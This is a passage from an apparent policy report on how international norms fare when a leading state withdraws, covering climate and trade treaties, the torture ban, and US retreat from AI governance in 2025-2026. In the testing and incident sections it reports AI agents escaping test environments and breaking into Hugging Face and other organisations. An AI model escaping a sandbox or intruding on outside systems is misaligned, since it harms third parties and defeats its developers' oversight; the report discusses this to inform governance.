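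That gave Russia, with 17.4%, the power to block the treaty, which it used to win concessions. Negotiators nearly doubled the credit it could claim for its forests. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin promised to speed up ratification. Kyoto took effect in February 2005, almost four years after the American rejection.

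The countries that kept their targets for the first period, 2008 to 2012, met them, although some bought credits from abroad, and emissions in the former communist countries had already fallen because their industries collapsed after 1990. Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, when it was far from meeting its target. Japan, Russia and New Zealand took no targets for the second period, which ran to 2020. Their governments objected that the treaty did not bind the largest emitters, by then China as well as the United States, so the American departure was only part of the reason.

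The EU stayed in the Kyoto Protocol throughout. It had already put much of its effort into its own law, including a market in emission permits that opened in January 2005, before Kyoto took effect. So European power stations would still have had to follow those rules if the EU had left Kyoto.

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, nearly every government sets its own climate target, and missing it does not breach the agreement. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave. No other country followed, and Nicaragua and Syria, which had stayed out, joined later that year. The US withdrawal took effect in November 2020 and lasted 107 days, until the country rejoined under President Biden. Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025, and it took effect a year later.

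Continued membership is weak evidence of the Paris Agreement's strength, because the agreement requires so little of its members. A government that wants to do less can set an easy target and stay in. The first US departure had a measurable financial cost, because Trump refused to pay the remaining $2 billion of the $3 billion the United States had promised to a fund for climate projects in poorer countries. It is much harder to tell whether the departure led other governments to set weaker targets.

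### The Trans-Pacific Partnership

Twelve countries around the Pacific signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, in February 2016. Trump withdrew the United States in January 2017. To take effect, the agreement needed ratification by all twelve countries within two years or, failing that, by at least six countries with 85% of the group's combined economic output. The United States had about 60% of that output, so the original treaty could not take effect without it.

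The other eleven countries wrote a new treaty that incorporated most of the old text. They dropped the test based on economic output, and the new agreement took effect in December 2018, after six had ratified it. They also suspended 22 provisions, about half of them on intellectual property. Most were American demands, such as longer copyright terms and extra protection for the makers of certain advanced drugs. The eleven had accepted them largely in return for access to the American market, which the United States was no longer offering.

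The members suspended the provisions instead of deleting them, so they can agree to restore them if the United States returns. So far the pact has grown without it, and Britain joined in December 2024. The remaining members kept the norm of lower trade barriers, but the stricter rules on drugs and copyright depended on the United States, which had wanted them.

### The ban on torture after 2001

The United States helped draft the UN Convention against Torture, which allows no exceptions, and ratified it in 1994. It never formally abandoned the ban on torture, but after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA held at least 119 people in a secret detention and interrogation programme that included torture. Government lawyers narrowed the definition of torture and argued that the president could override the ban, while officials publicly denied that the United States tortured anyone.

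The US government appeared to dispute only how the torture ban applied to suspected terrorists, but making an exception to a ban that permits none amounts to rejecting it. In *Breaking the Ban?*, Schmidt and Sikkink (2019) call this *covert validity contestation*. They then looked for damage to the norm outside the United States.

| Measure | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Acceptance | No country left the Convention, and its membership grew from more than 120 in 2000 to 162 by 2017. Ten of the new members refused to recognise some powers of its monitoring committee. |
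| Reactions | After 2000, 26 countries formally objected to reservations that seemed to undermine the Convention. Few had done so before. |
| Compliance | Average torture levels across 202 countries stayed roughly flat from 2000 to 2011. |
| Implementation | The number of countries with a standing invitation to UN human rights investigators rose from 32 in 2001 to 94 in 2011. |

The average combines countries that responded differently. Forty governments helped the CIA, for example by kidnapping suspects or hosting secret prisons. Their torture records were not significantly different from those of other countries before 2001, but became worse by comparison afterwards. Schmidt and Sikkink think these governments probably took their work with the CIA as permission to torture. In The Gambia, the speaker of parliament answered American criticism of secret detentions by comparing them with Guantánamo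 Bay.

Some governments might have become more abusive even without working with the CIA, because those that faced armed groups had more reason both to work with it and to torture prisoners. Schmidt and Sikkink did check whether investigators had simply reported more abuse in countries known to have helped. A major European inquiry in 2007 exposed several European governments, but nearly all the increase in 2006 and 2007 came from countries outside Europe.

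The best-supported finding is that democracies that had helped the CIA did not become more abusive afterwards, and that the governments that pushed back hardest often feared their own courts or voters. Dutch leaders worried that prisoners their soldiers captured in Afghanistan would end up in Guantánamo, which delayed a deployment by almost two and a half years. The Netherlands, Britain, Canada and Denmark later signed agreements with the Afghan government that let them check on prisoners they had handed over. Britain also began requiring the United States to submit requests for intelligence flights that passed through the country.

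Their fears were reasonable. In 2009 an Italian court convicted two Italians and, in their absence, 23 Americans over the kidnapping of a man in Milan. The CIA had sent him to Egypt, where he was tortured. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled against Macedonia, Poland, Italy, Romania and Lithuania for their part in the programme. Such rulings can also make a norm more precise. Lesch's *From Norm Violations to Norm Development* shows that European human rights bodies defined torture in the 1960s and 1970s while judging complaints against Greece and the United Kingdom.

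The ban on torture probably weakened most inside the United States, where public opinion moved in favour of torture. President Obama prohibited cruel treatment of detainees in 2009, which *How Norms Die* describes as arguably a resuscitation of the norm. But his administration held no one accountable for the earlier abuse, so a future American official would have less reason to fear prosecution than a Polish or Italian one.

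### What separates survival, thinning and collapse

A norm survives a departure if most other members keep following it in full. It *thins* if it loses members, content or force, and collapses if hardly anyone still follows it. Four conditions seem to affect the outcome, but these few cases are not enough to rank them precisely, especially since the United States is the departing country in almost all of them.

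| Departure | Outcome | What probably mattered most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Britain from the gold standard, 1931 | Collapse by 1936 | Close ties to Britain's currency and markets |
| US from Kyoto, 2001 | Survival, then thinning from 2011 | EU law, and the lack of limits on the largest emitters |
| US from Paris, first exit | Survival of membership, unclear effect on ambition | Undemanding obligations |
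| US from the Pacific trade agreement, 2017 | Original treaty lost, most rules kept | A ready replacement |
| US breach of the torture ban | Survival overall, thinning among some partners | Courts that could punish accomplices |

The first condition is how much the other members depend on the departing country's money or market. Many countries that left the gold standard soon after Britain traded heavily with it or kept their reserves in pounds, so staying would have made their exports expensive. The Pacific countries also lost a large market, but they still found it worthwhile to open trade with one another. Dependence is most dangerous when the departing country also enforced the norm, as the United States did with whaling. Collapse is not always a disaster, though, since countries that left gold early generally recovered faster from the Depression.

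Other members are also less likely to leave if the norm is part of their own law. The torture case suggests that such a law helps only where officials expect someone to enforce it. Many governments that tortured prisoners had ratified the Convention, and ratification alone did little to restrain them. In the threshold model, a law that no one enforces would not stop E from leaving.

The effect also depends on whether the departing government rejects the norm openly or breaks it secretly. Secrecy kept the United States from arguing publicly that torture was acceptable, and even governments that tortured prisoners, such as Syria's, condemned American abuses. But secrecy also let the United States draw dozens of governments into the abuse before critics knew enough to object. Critics can respond more easily to open departures, which vary in how much they reject. Bush opposed the Kyoto treaty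 but still proposed a voluntary emissions target. Trump told the UN in 2025 that climate change was a "con job", which challenges the reason for any climate agreement.

The alternatives open to the remaining members can preserve a norm or weaken it. The new Pacific agreement let eleven countries keep most of the rules they had negotiated, and the agreements with Afghanistan gave the Dutch and others a way to protect prisoners without American cooperation. In 1931, the obvious alternative for a country on the gold standard was to let its currency fall. It needed no one else's consent to do so, and its departure made it harder for the others to stay.

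## What happened to AI norms when the US government stepped back?

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety. The order had used the Defense Production Act to require developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and share their safety test results. Few models, if any, had reached that threshold by then, and the Commerce Department had not finished its rule for regular reports. The revocation ended the main federal requirement for frontier developers before it had much effect.

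Over the next twenty-two months, the US government rejected some international texts and signed others. It renamed its AI safety institute and gave it new tasks, and by mid-2026 it was asking developers for early access to their models, which Biden's order had not required. This withdrawal was less consistent than the US exits from the Kyoto Protocol or the Trans-Pacific Partnership, and its effects vary by norm.

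### What Washington left and what it kept

Three weeks after the revocation, the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement of an AI summit in Paris. Canada's Prime Minister's Office (2025) lists 58 states as signatories, including China and India, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. The statement was mostly about access, openness and sustainability, so the American refusal did little to weaken norms on testing. Britain objected on different grounds. According to ICT4Peace's *The Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), a government spokesman said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did too little on national security. The paper suggests that Britain mainly wanted to stay close to Washington.

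In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre kept its voluntary testing agreements with developers but focused on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its new duties were to assess foreign models and to resist foreign regulation that the department considers a burden on American companies. That September it published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it found less capable and less secure than American ones.

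The United States did not withdraw from every international AI agreement. In February 2025, the Government of Canada (2025) still listed it among the 13 signatories of the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights, which the Biden administration had signed five months earlier. But the treaty's rules apply only in countries that ratify it, so signing alone commits the United States to little.

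A year after Paris, the United States signed the New Delhi Declaration from India's AI summit. Fortune (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organisations supported the declaration when it was released. The American think tank Brookings later counted 91 supporters besides the United States, including the rest of the G7 and China, and MeriTalk also lists Iran and Russia. The declaration is not binding and groups its aims under seven headings, such as AI for science and wider access to AI resources. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, led the American delegation and said "We totally reject global governance of AI" in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

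He also complained that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance kept up "a general atmosphere of fear". The United States still took part in the Dialogue's July 2026 meeting in Geneva, but only at working level, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). In September, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reported.

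The US government was more willing to talk with China. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) argues that Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 helped move AI into a more pragmatic setting. Two days before Trump's UN speech, senior officials from both countries pledged further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

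### Washington's reasons

Vice President J.D. Vance made the administration's case at the 2025 Paris summit, arguing that AI could bring a new industrial revolution only if governments let developers take risks, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*.

In New Delhi, Kratsios argued that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He compared AI to nuclear power, which he thinks fear held back for decades. He also argued that governance has to be local because needs differ from place to place, and that central control in the name of safety makes tyranny more likely.

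The point about established companies has some merit, since large developers can most easily afford tests and audits. But the American state laws exempt developers with revenue of $500 million or less from most requirements. The point about local rules mainly concerns who should write them. In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, Washington denied the validity of global AI governance, but it never disputed that developers should test their models. Kratsios even called some regulation necessary to earn the public's trust.

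Instead of common rules, he offered other countries American chips and models, with loans to buy them and volunteers to help install them. The offer has had a mixed reception. The export programme's first round drew 78 applications, though officials had expected hundreds, according to ASPI's *Whose rules for AI?* (2026). In June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a pro-growth statement on AI at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. A few weeks later, specialists at a Brookings discussion said that many members wanted reassurance about access to American models, because the Commerce Department had just cut off access to Fable 5.

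### Four norms, before and after

| Norm | Main instruments in January 2025 | What Washington removed | Main instruments now | Practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing before release | Biden's order, the 2023 White House pledges, the Seoul commitments, two agreements with the US institute | Biden's order | EU AI Act and Code, state laws, five agreements with CAISI, the June 2026 review | Continues, with more government access |
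| Publishing a safety framework | Seoul commitments | Nothing | State laws | More companies publish, but some promises are weaker |
| Reporting serious incidents | G7 code of conduct | Nothing significant | EU AI Act and Code, California's law | More disclosure, often at the company's discretion |
| Sharing test results between countries | Network of safety institutes, US–British cooperation | Nothing formally, but the US institute's priorities changed | The same network under a new name | Patchy |

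The EU had already adopted the AI Act by January 2025, but its duties for general-purpose models did not begin until August.

**Testing before release** lost one policy tool and later gained several. When Trump took office, the US institute had agreements with only two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The executive order of June 2026 then invited developers to give the government up to 30 days of early access.

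More access does not guarantee more testing. Brookings notes that the June order gives no purpose for the 30 days of access beyond deciding which models it covers. The Treasury and two security agencies lead the process, and CAISI's parent agency, NIST, is only consulted. Government cyber specialists could therefore have a model for a month without anyone checking whether it helps with biological weapons, unless CAISI does so under its separate agreement.

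In July, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, proposed an American standards body that would review the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. He modelled it loosely on FINRA, the US securities industry's self-regulatory body. According to ASPI, critics said the proposal came in the middle of a wider White House dispute over testing models before release.

The tests themselves have also become dangerous. In July OpenAI said its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken into other organisations during tests, The Straits Times reports. The norm of testing before release is based on the assumption that a model can do little harm until customers have it. These companies were following the norm when the harm occurred, so the norm now needs to cover how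 securely they run the tests.

Publishing a safety framework was never a federal requirement, so Trump had nothing to repeal. The companies had promised in Seoul to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit. Later summits were the obvious place to check whether they had, but the series changed direction. According to TIME, the "frontier AI commitments" from the India summit did not overtly mention earlier summits' efforts at coordination.

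State legislatures took over from the federal government in 2026, and large developers subject to California's law must now publish a safety framework. Companies can still weaken the commitments in those frameworks, as Anthropic did when it retreated from its pledge to pause. The practice of publishing frameworks has survived better than the promise to hold back a dangerous model, and that promise now has legal weight mainly through the EU's Code.

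**Reporting serious incidents** was the least developed of the four norms when Trump returned to office, and it has grown the most since then. The G7's 2023 code encouraged developers to share information about incidents but could not require it. California now requires them to report critical safety incidents to the state. Brookings notes that officials in New York and California have coordinated on what counts as an incident, because incompatible definitions would make reports hard to compare.

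California's definition is narrow, however. Two of the four kinds of incident it covers, the theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model, count only if someone is hurt or killed. An agent that escapes from a test and hacks another company without injuring anyone would probably qualify only if it had deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The EU's Code is broader because it requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, within five days. The public learned of the break-in at Hugging Face because OpenAI described it, and it is hard to tell how many similar cases companies have not disclosed.

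**Sharing test results between countries** was the norm that depended most on the United States, and it has weakened the most. In late 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, and the American and British institutes published joint reports on one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The network still exists, but its members have dropped "safety" from its name and now call it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

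American and British government testers still work on some of the same models, as they did on Fable 5, though the Commerce Department's June letter also covered the British institute. The EU's AI Office receives Model Reports in confidence. Governments may therefore know more about frontier models than they did in January 2025 but share little of that knowledge with one another.

### Who tried to fill the gap?

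| Text | Governments | United States | China | Britain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | No |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations at first | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agreement to found WAICO, July 2026 | 29 | No | Yes | No |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | 20, and the European Commission | No | No | No |
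| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6, with ten companies | No | No | No |

The stronger an agreement's safety commitments, the fewer governments have signed it. The United States and China both accepted the New Delhi Declaration, which commits them to very little.

In September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 first signatories include the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. They ask companies for safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also say UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when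 a model crosses a capability threshold.

Britain and France, like the United States and China, did not sign the Call, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted. The Call creates no agency, specifies no threshold, and asks companies for mandatory testing, which only governments can impose. Eight of the 20 signatories belong to the EU, whose AI Act already requires a version of this testing. The other twelve signatures would have more effect if those countries now wrote the requirement into their own law.

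Sixteen of the 20 countries that supported the September text had signed the Paris statement in 2025. The other four, Bahrain, Iceland, Moldova and Türkiye, were new supporters, but the total was about a third of the number that had signed the Paris statement.

President Macron of France held a meeting of about fifty people, some by video, on 9 November. It ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The governments that signed were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), which took its list from the Canadian prime minister's office. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also includes Japan, which is not on that list. The ten companies that signed were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging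 Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of what they agreed:

- Governments, developers and researchers will set up a common way to evaluate advanced models, building on the international network of institutes. It will cover cyberattacks, biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological risks, and loss of control.
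- They will publish results that are not sensitive in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.
- They will strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents.
- Developers will disclose known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and have a way to shut a model down.
- Governments will open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders.

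The repository would most help the norm that has fared worst, because it would put test results from several countries in one place. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology law scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the contents but that they would never work without regulators to follow up on them.

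Five of the six governments had already signed the September Call, so France was the only new one. The Paris Call also added companies, but only five of the sixteen that first signed the Seoul commitments signed in Paris. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* names Google and Meta among the absentees. The US Treasury Secretary took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign.

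### China's new organisation

China responded to the American departure with the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, and President Xi Jinping himself attended the Shanghai AI conference, where the premier had given the main speech in earlier years. WAICO's provisional headquarters is in Shanghai.

Guey and colleagues scored WAICO from its founding announcement, as open to every state and having almost no formal structure. The signed agreement should raise its score for structure, because a charter and a defined membership are worth a point each. Its breadth is more limited in practice, since any state may join but only 29 have, or 15% of the UN's 193 members.

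They also predicted that few countries would belong to both WAICO and the Global Partnership on AI. The early membership fits this fairly well, since specialists at the Brookings discussion said that no Western country had signed. But the same specialists said the signatories were concentrated among large emerging economies, and two of the largest such economies, India and Brazil, belong to the Global Partnership, so the two memberships may still overlap. Checking the prediction properly requires comparing the two membership lists.

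The small number of African members is more surprising, because Chinese officials presented WAICO as a way to help countries build their own AI and close the gap with richer ones, and African governments have much to gain from that. Some of the specialists thought China had done more for these governments by releasing models that anyone can download than through diplomacy, which would give them less reason to join.

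So far WAICO includes none of the four norms. The specialists saw it as mostly for show, without clear commitments. In ASPI's digest, Alex Colville called the Shanghai conference a "shopfront" and reported that technicians at one leading Chinese lab considered catastrophic risks overrated. China's rules may be moving faster than its diplomacy here, since Chinese law now includes the risk categories of the international scientific reports on AI safety. But China has not tied those rules to anyone else's.

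### Middle powers

The countries behind the September and November texts are mostly *middle powers*, which are much weaker than the United States and China but strong enough to influence others. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) offers a theory of why they may have more influence than their size suggests. Even full access to a model may not reveal why it behaves as it does, so regulators rely on audits, certificates and test reports, and the countries that run trusted testing bodies gain influence. The United States and China cannot easily verify each other's claims about AI, so a capable third country could do it for them.

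Tran studies South Korea, Singapore and India and finds three strategies. A country can delay its commitments to keep its options open, side with one power on only some subjects, or help find common ground between rival systems of rules.

India did the last of these in February 2026, when it got the United States and China to sign the same declaration, but only with a text that commits them to nothing. Singapore signed the September Call, and its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, argued that cross-border risks need cross-border safeguards. South Korea and India signed neither the September Call nor the Paris Call. Kazakhstan, which Tran does not discuss, may be the best example of keeping options open. It joined Pax Silica in June 2026, its president was on the guest list for Shanghai in July, and he signed the September Call.

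Canada has been the most active. Prime Minister Mark Carney signed both texts, suggested a "technology stability" board to other leaders and urged the United States, China and France to join Canada in regulating AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech*. In *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, Karadeglija (2026) reported that when journalists asked Carney's AI minister whether Canada was taking the lead, the minister pointed instead to domestic bills and to $150 million for Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI.

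Britain is in the strongest position in Tran's terms, because its AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release. Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the institute's help at Macron's meeting, but Britain is not on the list of signatories. He wants AI high on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Japan also took part in the meeting, and its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries may choose different ways to monitor models.

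The theory's weak point is access to models. A British tester can examine an American model only if the developer agrees and Washington does not forbid it, and the June letter showed how quickly Washington can forbid it. The middle powers can do more where they have a market to offer, which mostly means the EU, since it is larger than any of them. The middle powers can also legislate at home. Buza and Yönt Gökcen list an Australian bill from September that would deal with a "kill switch" for AI.

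### Why did most of the norms survive?

The US government later resumed its support for AI testing. By the summer of 2026, it was making stronger demands for early access to models than it had under Biden. There is therefore less than a year and a half of evidence on how the testing norm fares without American support, from January 2025 to the spring of 2026.

During the first half of that period, no law in the United States or the EU specifically required frontier developers to test their models, but they kept testing them. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to a model for the first time. The simplest explanation is company interest, since a developer wants to find a dangerous fault before its customers do, and rules can hold back less careful rivals. The day after Trump's UN speech, Roytburg (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that the heads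 of Anthropic and OpenAI were on their way to the UN to ask for oversight.

Companies' self-interest did not stop developers from loosening their most expensive promises. The government can also change which practices are profitable. For example, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

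Access to the European market is harder to separate from company interest, because developers knew in early 2025 that the AI Act's duties were coming in August. The EU does seem to have reached companies that would not have acted voluntarily. Elon Musk's xAI signed at least the Code's safety chapter, and Meta must comply with the Act even though it did not sign the Code.

State law is the best explanation for published frameworks and incident reports since January 2026, but a poor one for anything earlier. The states did not act only because the federal government stepped back, since California's legislature passed its first frontier AI bill in 2024, when Biden was president.

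The structure of the network also mattered, because Biden's order was one of several instruments and the others did not depend on it to stay in force. If structure mattered most, the norms backed by the most instruments should have done best. Testing had the most and did well, while sharing results had few and did badly. But sharing is also the norm governments have most reason to resist, because it means handing over secrets, so either explanation could account for its failure. The promise to hold back a dangerous model is a more useful case. It had some support from both the Seoul commitments and the EU's Code, but companies had a strong commercial reason to weaken it, and Anthropic did. This suggests that interest counts for more than structure, though it is only one promise.

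The new declarations are weak evidence for any of these explanations. The September Call refers to AI systems that had bypassed safeguards and broken into real systems, and it was signed two months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The signatories might have signed it under any US administration.

Testing probably continued in 2025 because it served companies' interests, and laws have since made it harder for companies to stop testing or publishing their frameworks. It is unclear how long this will last. More than twenty countries followed Britain off the gold standard within about fifteen months, and nothing similar has happened to AI norms in the twenty-two months since the US government stepped back. But Canada announced its withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol ten years after the United States rejected it, and a decline that slow in AI norms would hardly be visible yet.

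## Would one central body make norms more durable than many linked ones?

The norm of testing AI models before release outlasted Washington's withdrawal in 2025 without a central body to defend it. Sharing test results between governments, which a central body could organise, fared worse. Researchers were already debating by 2020 whether to create such a body. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) drew on the history of other international regimes to consider what AI governance might gain or lose from centralisation.

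They use "centralisation" to mean the extent to which a single global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues. (The network measure of the same name counts links, not authority.) Trade governance is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while environmental policy is spread over hundreds of agreements.

### Six considerations from 2020

Cihon and colleagues weigh six considerations. Two favour a central body, two count against it, and two could go either way.

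Political power is one argument for centralisation. The WTO became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaching its rules. Without a central authority, treaties can work against each other for decades. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases and so became a problem for climate policy.

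The WTO is a less convincing example now. The United States has blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals court, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. The EU, China and others set up a substitute for disputes among themselves. Cihon and colleagues suspected that central economic institutions might owe their power to American support, and the WTO's troubles suggest they were right.

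Efficiency and participation also favour a central body, because a small government can follow one forum more easily than ten. Of the arguments for a central body, this one has held up best. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7 countries belonged to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while a hundred states belonged to none. UA.News' *UN Secretary-General Guterres calls for discussing global AI safety rules* reports that 111 of the countries taking part in the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, had never joined such discussions before.

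The main arguments against centralisation are that it is slow and brittle. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. The trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to produce cuts of 38% among 125 countries. UN talks on autonomous weapons seem to fit this pattern. They began in 2014, and governments recently extended them to 2028, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. But new institutions can form quickly. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, by a former OECD chief of staff, points to the International Energy Agency, which governments founded soon after the 1973 oil shock. China's AI organisation, WAICO, went from proposal to signed agreement in a year, though it has few commitments so far.

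A central body is brittle in the sense that it may fail to adapt, or companies may capture it by lobbying in one place. If it failed publicly, that could also discredit later proposals. Cihon and colleagues add that a decentralised system fails only if all its parts fail at once, though that is more likely when one government funds several of them.

The other argument against a strong central body is that strict rules put countries off, while loose ones achieve little. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. The other members ended up with weaker obligations, and the United States left anyway, twice. AI declarations show the same trade-off, but they can gain members without weakening their wording. The September 2026 call for control of frontier models grew from 20 states to 32 by late November, according to HeadTopics'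 *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, though it is not binding, so states commit to little by signing it.

Forum shopping can help or hurt. Campaigners against landmines left a deadlocked UN forum and won a ban through a separate treaty, but governments can also move an issue to a body that will do nothing. A universal forum has not stopped governments from building others. China and its partners signed the WAICO agreement nine days after the Global Dialogue closed. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling WAICO a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative. A central AI body would probably deter forum shopping only if members lost something valuable by going elsewhere.

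A central body can prevent contradictory mandates, but separate institutions sometimes coordinate on their own. Many trade agreements eventually came together in the WTO, although that took decades. In AI, California and New York coordinated their incident definitions, but no one coordinated the June export order with the British testers it affected.

Cihon and colleagues concluded that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation, and that researchers should first monitor whether existing institutions conflict, coordinate and fill gaps on their own. Those institutions have a mixed record on these points. The hardest gap to fill is in handling incidents that cross borders. If a model escapes from a test in one country and breaks into a company in another, no international body has the authority to investigate.

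### From a world framework to no framework

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres asked governments to develop a "multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The framework would cover safety testing, standards, transparency and independent evaluation of frontier models.

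The proposal would create a central text but no central regulator. In *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation on AI*, Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told Goldberg that it was not "uniform global regulation". Countries would make their own choices but share terminology, comparable evaluations and lessons from serious incidents. It is unclear how overseers could examine a model if its developer refused.

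The timetable is tight. Governments can discuss the framework at the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, a Swiss summit in June and the G20 summit in December. But Guterres leaves office at the end of this month, and Brookings notes that the Dialogue's mandate covers only one more meeting. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres wants about $3 billion in initial pledges for a fund to help countries build AI capacity, but the summit's closing declaration named no donors.

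Some advocates want a stronger institution. In 2023 Guterres and OpenAI's Sam Altman both suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) argues that African countries need a strong UN role because they mostly use frontier models that others build, yet may bear a disproportionate share of the harm. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, points to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which governments created in 1944 to replace a patchwork of national air rules. But aviation was an easier case because an airline cannot fly abroad unless other countries let it land, whereas an AI developer can often reach foreign users over the internet without permission.

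Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, would rather give existing institutions more capacity and better coordination than create a new central body. They call the current arrangement a "weak regime complex", in which institutions sometimes draw on one another's work but mostly operate separately. A new body, they argue, would face two problems: governments distrust each other because they see AI as a source of advantage, and international institutions already overlap and adapt slowly. But existing bodies face the same problems. More than a year after UNESCO's members adopted its AI recommendation, fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO to implement the policy tools.

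Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, defend the decentralised system as the best fit for a fast-moving technology. They compare it to the internet, where data can take another path if one fails, and they see duplicated efforts as natural experiments. The comparison is limited because a rule can become weaker when governments move it to another forum, whereas data arrives unchanged whichever path it takes.

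CFR's *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* accepts that national rules are incompatible and predicts that the important decisions will be made where AI is used, such as in banks and hospitals. This advice is practical for a company but does little to help a country when a foreign AI agent hacks one of its banks.

Matthijs Maas, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, has since published a book on the subject, *Architectures of Global AI Governance*. According to the publisher's abstract on the Institute for Law & AI's website, many approaches will be too static unless they adapt to changes in how people use AI, in international law and in the politics among AI institutions. The book offers tools for choosing between designs, and Maas deliberately does not recommend a single one.

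Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the UN's AI advisory body, thinks the book neglects power. He notes that it uses the word "we" more than 400 times but never mentions an architect. In his view, a few private companies make many of the most important decisions, and governments use their power inconsistently, as when the United States wrote a worldwide chip rule and then declined to enforce it. He recalls that when the UN discussed new AI institutions in 2024, there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious. He expects major institutional change only after a crisis.

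### What is left if the largest member leaves?

A central body can lose its largest member and still connect the rest, unless that member paid for it or could block its work. So a body's durability depends on its funding, its staff, the legal force of its rules and whether someone else can take over.

When a member leaves a central body, the lost funding is the easiest effect to calculate. If the largest member pays 22% of the budget and leaves, the others have to pay 28% more to keep the budget the same. If it pays half, they have to pay twice as much. The United States, which had been providing about 8% of UNESCO's budget, announced in 2025 that it would leave at the end of 2026.

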